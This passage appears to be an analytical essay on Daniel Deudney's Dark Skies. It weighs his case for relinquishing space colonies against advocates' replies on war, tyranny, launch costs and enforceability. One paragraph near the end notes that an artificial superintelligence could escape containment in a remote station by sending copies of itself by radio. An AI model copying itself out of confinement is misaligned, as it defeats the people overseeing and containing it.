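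The advocates have a stronger case on war. Skran explains Deudney's idea of "violence interdependence", meaning how easily people can attack one another, by comparing two people on distant islands with two people in a locked room. Settlements would be more like the islands. Missiles from Mars would take months to reach a habitat near Saturn, and an attacker would have to destroy thousands of scattered targets at once to avoid retaliation. In a vacuum, a nuclear bomb makes no blast wave, and there is no wind to spread its fallout. These are good reasons to think a war would be unlikely to kill everyone everywhere. They are less reassuring for people on Earth, which can't move out of the way and where everyone shares one atmosphere.

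Skran argues that Earth will one day matter so little that nobody will bother to attack it. He compares it to Luxembourg and asks why China would want to bomb such a place. But Germany occupied Luxembourg in both world wars. Globus expects the abundant resources of space to remove the usual motives for war, and expects settlements to avoid provoking anyone because they are fragile. He then concedes that it is "impossible to say" whether settlement would make war more or less likely, which is closer to what the evidence supports.

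Skran has a strong reply on world government. One power could rule Earth from orbit only if the others let it, so the worst outcome would be for most governments to take Deudney's advice while one ignored it. Any policy of restraint has to address that risk. But the reply relies on rival powers building up in orbit side by side, and Deudney fears that such rivalry will end in war. Globus points out that North and South Korea faced similar threats, but only the North became totalitarian. This shows that danger doesn't always produce tyranny, but Deudney claims only that it makes tyranny more likely.

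Skran partly agrees with Deudney about freedom inside the colonies. He writes that small settlements will need a "captain and crew" with wide powers, and that some could become "little more than slave colonies" unless everyone has an absolute right to leave. He wants a treaty, the "Solar Accords", to guarantee that right and ban the most dangerous technologies. Anyone founding a settlement would have to join. If the treaty held, it would answer much of Deudney's case. But a settlement that no longer needed Earth could repudiate it, and Skran's main evidence that it wouldn't is that everyone would share an interest in survival. People on Earth already share that interest, and it hasn't led them to get rid of nuclear weapons.

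The advocates have less to say against unforeseeable disasters. Globus grants the point and adds that someone could have said the same about the first flint arrowheads. A reviewer for the American journal The New Atlantis has a similar reservation, although the book shook the reviewer's long-held belief in expansion. The reviewer finds Deudney's arguments strong individually, but thinks that together they allow so little risk that almost any action would look unacceptable. This criticism seems right about unknown dangers in particular, since they count against every new technology and could also arise if people stayed on Earth.

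Skran's case for hurrying depends on how long humanity will remain able to settle space. If the time is too short, he reasons, humanity dies out whatever it does. If it is very long, humanity survives even at a slow pace. In between, only a hard push succeeds, so pushing can help and can never hurt. This reasoning works only if the push itself creates no risk of extinction, which Deudney denies. If Deudney is right, hurrying could cause extinction when there was plenty of time to go slowly, so the choice would depend on how much time we think there is.

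## What Deudney would do instead

Instead of a hard push for settlement, Deudney proposes what *Dark Skies* calls an "Earth-oriented space program". According to Law & Liberty's *Should We Boldly Go?*, a review of the book, he acknowledges the value of weather satellites and GPS. He also wants more study of Earth and the rest of the cosmos, mostly with satellites and robotic probes but partly through joint work aboard the International Space Station. Kenneth Roy, a retired engineer who writes about making other planets habitable, says in his own review that Deudney doesn't object to communication satellites.

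Ben Bramble's *Lunacy* proposes a more restrictive programme than Deudney's. Foust quotes Bramble as wanting new space activities to be "purely scientific ones, run collaboratively by governments", and objects that this would probably rule out satellite communications and navigation. Deudney would keep both, so the objection doesn't apply to him.

Deudney may even accept some people on other worlds. *In Search of Global Security* (McKenna, 2021) lists Mars missions and lunar bases among the book's projects for international cooperation, and Bowen says that Deudney isn't afraid of a small base on Mars, only of what it might become.

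### Robots, crews and the price of a seat

Deudney told Michael Robinson that the cost of putting a human into space and keeping them alive is "about the same as it was 50 years ago", while probes have become steadily cheaper. In the Literary Hub transcript, he explains that the most important advances were not unique to space. The solid-state physics that made the internet possible also gave probes better sensors, computers and radio links. It helped astronauts much less, because they still need air, water and a way home.

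His cost claim was already out of date for trips to orbit in 2020. The space shuttle, which NASA retired in 2011, cost about $1.5 billion per flight on average and carried up to seven people, so a seat cost over $200 million. NASA's inspector general estimated in 2019 that a seat on SpaceX's Crew Dragon capsule would cost about $55 million. But prices stopped falling. In 2022 NASA ordered five more Crew Dragon flights for $1.4 billion, or about $72 million a seat. SpaceX's list price for a Falcon 9 launch rose from $62 million in 2020 to about $70 million in 2024, although reusing boosters has probably made its own costs much lower than that.

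Deudney was about right about the Moon. Apollo 17 carried three astronauts and cost roughly $450 million in 1972, or over $3 billion in today's money. In 2022, NASA's inspector general estimated that each of the first four launches of Artemis, the agency's programme to return to the Moon, would cost $4.1 billion. With four astronauts aboard, that is about $1 billion each, similar to Apollo. Keeping people alive in space also remains expensive. NASA spends around $3 billion a year on the space station, including transport, which is over $1 million a day for each member of the usual crew of seven.

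ESCAPADE, a pair of probes that left for Mars in November 2025, cost about $80 million, not much more than one seat on Crew Dragon. More ambitious missions are still expensive. The Perseverance rover, for example, cost $2.7 billion. Even so, Deudney has a good case that knowledge alone rarely justifies sending people. His argument won't persuade anyone who wants to live on Mars, because a robot can't do that for them.

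### What the book would give up, and for how long

Milligan describes the book's remedy as "reverse, regulate, and relinquish" and thinks relinquishing does most of the work. George Perkovich's review in Issues in Science and Technology and the one in Law & Liberty together give a fairly full list of recommendations:

| Activity | Recommendation in *Dark Skies* |
|---|---|
| Nuclear-armed ballistic missiles | Dismantle all of them |
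| Orbiting weapons that attack objects in orbit | Prevent their development and deployment |
| Large structures in Earth orbit | Relinquish |
| Colonies on Mars and the asteroids | Relinquish |
| Changing the orbits of asteroids | Develop only through an international effort |
| Outer Space Treaty | Strengthen it to cover more military activities |
| Observing Earth and exploring for science | Expand |

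The ban on large structures would stop Bezos's orbital habitats and the solar power stations that some advocates hope will supply Earth with clean energy. Deudney sees no reason to think such projects would solve Earth's energy and environmental problems at a sensible price.

Deudney wants to stop colonies before they start. In a passage Perkovich quotes, he compares a Mars colony to the first cancer cell in a body and writes that "its peril lies in what it will become". This position is hard to reconcile with cooperative missions to Mars, unless a treaty could separate a research base from the beginnings of a colony. Antarctica suggests that it could, since thousands of people work there each summer but depend on supplies from outside and eventually go home.

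The publicity for Deudney's interviews left it unclear whether he wants humanity to abandon space colonies or postpone them. He is clearer in the book, where he judges ambitious expansion undesirable "for at least several centuries" but concedes that in the very long term humanity must leave Earth to survive. According to Law & Liberty, he would reconsider only once humanity has effectively regulated nuclear weapons and stopped wrecking the systems that support life on Earth. Cody Fenwick, in *Summary of and thoughts on Dark Skies by Daniel Deudney*, thinks Deudney comes close to saying that expansion could never be safe.

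Nobody alive today would notice the difference, but it matters a lot to the backup argument. Waiting 500 years would use up almost none of the time before the Sun makes Earth uninhabitable. The main risk of waiting is that a disaster kills everyone in that time.

### The techno-political spectrum

At Loyola in February 2025, Deudney explained the general approach behind these recommendations. The Greyhound describes his "techno-political spectrum" as a scale of attitudes to technology that is independent of the political left and right. People at one end champion technological expansion, and people at the other fear its effects on the environment and human life.

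Byron Williston, reviewing *Dark Skies* for Boston Review, reports that Deudney calls the extremes "Promethean Technophilia" and "Luddite Technophobia". Deudney places himself between them as a "Cautious Soterian", after Soteria, the Greek goddess of safety. He would slow the race into space and accept "regulatory restraints and even selective relinquishments".

The spectrum helps explain why Deudney could make the same case on Nicholas Kiersey's left-wing show Fully Automated and to James Pethokoukis, who favors free markets. The name of Kiersey's show plays on "fully automated luxury communism", the hope that machines could give everyone a life of plenty. The two hosts would disagree about who should own the rockets, but Deudney asks both audiences whether anyone should use them to build colonies. The description of Kiersey's episode doesn't include Kiersey's response.

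According to the notes for Pethokoukis's episode on Ricochet, nobody fully understands the risks of expansion, but Deudney doesn't seem to have made his host less enthusiastic. In a later edition of his newsletter, Pethokoukis writes that the new space race "promises to propel humanity to the moon, Mars, and maybe beyond".

### Can humanity learn safety the way householders did?

Deudney's main example at Loyola was the ordinary home. Over a long history of trial and error, people have surrounded it with protections such as medicine, building inspections and insurance. "We've got a good track record," he said, and "what we have to do is scale this up".

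Trial and error works for houses because there are many of them and a town can survive losing one. If a town has 1,000 houses and each has a 1% chance of burning down in a given year, it will have about ten fires a year, and the survivors can study each one and change the building rules. A civilisation with the same 1% annual risk has a 63% chance of being destroyed within a century, possibly without an earlier disaster to learn from, and nobody would be left to change the rules afterwards.

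The example has some use, because some large dangers do give warnings. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 frightened Washington and Moscow into setting up a hotline the next year. Chemists worked out in 1974 that certain refrigerants could destroy the ozone layer, and governments agreed to restrict them in 1987. But the chemists relied on theory and laboratory results, without waiting for a catastrophe. For the worst dangers, humanity has to depend on that kind of foresight, which is much less reliable than experience.

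The example also fits poorly with the book's argument. If trial and error worked at the scale of civilisation, the sensible policy would be to found a few small colonies and see what happened. Deudney's case for relinquishing colonies is strongest if trial and error doesn't work, because the first serious error might leave no chance to try again. Musk also promotes settling Mars as insurance, so that comparison is a problem for Deudney too. He would have to argue that settling Mars raises the risk of the disaster it is meant to insure against.

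He ended on the more modest claim that "we cannot stop the progress of technology, but we can steer". This is consistent with giving up colonies, since people can reject one use of technology without stopping its progress. It doesn't explain how billions of people with competing interests would agree on a direction.

### Could anyone enforce the restraints?

Milligan sees no real political path to relinquishment. He wishes humanity had given up nuclear weapons before they became normal, but finds it hard to imagine how it could have. He thinks even a tenfold increase in the danger wouldn't make up for the missing institutions. He is not persuaded by the book's claim that nothing as difficult and dangerous as colonising space can be inevitable.

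Danger alone hasn't stopped governments, as Milligan says, but difficulty might. Nuclear weapons gave the first countries to build them an immediate military advantage. A Mars colony would absorb money for decades before it could return anything, so a government would lose much less by giving one up, unless it wanted prestige or a long-term lead. Law & Liberty points out that large space projects would be easy to monitor, but raises the question of what other countries would do if the United States or China broke the agreement.

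Deudney's account of the Outer Space Treaty suggests that countries should negotiate early, because they give up claims more easily before they know who will come out ahead. As McKenna reports it, neither superpower knew in 1967 which of them would reach the Moon first, so both gave up any claim to territory there. SpaceX's lead in launching has already given the United States less reason to bargain.

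Recent experience is mixed. Salter recounts that after Russia blew up one of its own satellites in 2021, the United States pledged not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles, and 155 countries backed the idea in a United Nations vote. The pledge covered only that kind of test, and four years later the United States acknowledged that it had weapons in orbit.

Deudney would leave asteroid deflection to a consortium whose members promise never to act alone. McKenna objects that the promise can't guarantee that nobody will defect. The reviewer for The New Atlantis thinks the slowness of international bodies offers some protection, because members who have to argue before moving an asteroid are less likely to use it as a weapon. The same slowness could be fatal if a comet appeared with little warning.

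Roy says Deudney's worries extend to artificial intelligence, nanotechnology, and the genetic and cybernetic alteration of human beings. He objects that he expects someone to develop all of these on Earth whatever happens in space, unless a totalitarian world government prevents it. He's already partly right, because artificial intelligence has advanced enormously since his 2020 review without space colonies. Fenwick makes a similar complaint about colonies, saying the book doesn't deal with the coercion needed to keep humanity on Earth. He adds that a sufficiently frightening account of space could justify extreme oppression, the same ends-and-means reasoning Deudney criticises in the expansionists.

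Deudney's answer on world government, according to McKenna, is that treaties and cooperation should complement the system of independent states without replacing it. That could be enough to prevent colonies. Nobody can launch a fleet to Mars in secret, and the Outer Space Treaty already makes governments responsible for supervising their companies in space, so a government could stop a colony by refusing launch licences. A ban on artificial superintelligence or genetic enhancement would require much closer surveillance, because people can do that work inside ordinary buildings. Roy's warning therefore applies far more strongly to a general programme of restraint than to a ban on colonies.

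Roy and Globus would instead use space to contain these technologies, by putting dangerous research in remote stations that someone could destroy if something went wrong. This might work for a microbe, but it is less convincing for artificial superintelligence, which could send copies of itself by radio. In Fenwick's summary, Deudney thinks distance would make AI more dangerous, because people on Earth couldn't stop a faraway colony from building it. Deudney spends little of the book on how AI would affect the rest of his argument.

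### What restraint might cost

In *Book review*, the blogger Bayesian Investor says Deudney offers little evidence that his policies would produce better results than the expansionists'. The blogger suspects that wealth and longer lives have made people less willing to fight, and that the technologies Deudney distrusts would increase both. If so, restraining them could make war more likely. The blogger admits being uneasy that the evidence is weak on both sides.

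Deudney and Bayesian Investor disagree less about colonies, though, than they seem to. Bayesian Investor considers settlement a low priority, probably to begin a few decades from now, partly because natural resources matter less than they used to. In 2014, natural resources made up about half the wealth of low-income countries but only 3% of the wealth of rich ones. If those figures are a guide, a rich civilisation would lose little by leaving the asteroids alone for a while. The blogger's charge that Deudney is "mostly blind or indifferent" to benefits is more serious when it concerns medicine or AI.

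Milligan worries about the loss to science, because he thinks planetary research needs substantial infrastructure in space and climate change makes that research urgent. His main example is that people recognised Earth's greenhouse effect because they had already found one on Venus. But Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 how carbon dioxide would warm Earth, before scientists found the effect on Venus. Research on Venus improved the understanding of extreme warming, but it relied on telescopes and robotic probes, which Deudney would keep. Milligan's argument is stronger for future work, such as studying ice on the Moon and Mars, where larger bases might help.

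The reviewer for The New Atlantis imagines a European around 1700 who foresees the wars, ecological damage and destruction of indigenous peoples that colonising the Americas would bring, and who urges governments to minimise contact. The reviewer doubts that Deudney can say whether following that advice would have made a better world. The comparison is less favourable to expansion than it looks, because the people who suffered most were already living in the Americas. Mars has no known inhabitants, so a mistake there would most endanger the settlers and everyone on Earth. The reviewer also worries, more practically, that the world might fail to control global warming and then need large sunshades in space, which Deudney's ban on orbital structures would have made harder to build.

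The largest possible loss from relinquishment depends on whose lives matter morally. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that a civilisation spread across space could support a vast number of worthwhile lives. Bayesian Investor remarks that where Bostrom sees 10³² people, Deudney sees 10³² aliens. Deudney expects settlers to change until they are no longer human, and he seems to give such beings little moral weight. Fenwick calls this one of the weakest parts of the book, since descendants unlike us could still have lives worth living. Someone who agrees with Fenwick will see permanent relinquishment as an enormous loss. Even on that view, we would lose far less by delaying for several centuries, provided humanity survives the delay and can still leave afterwards.
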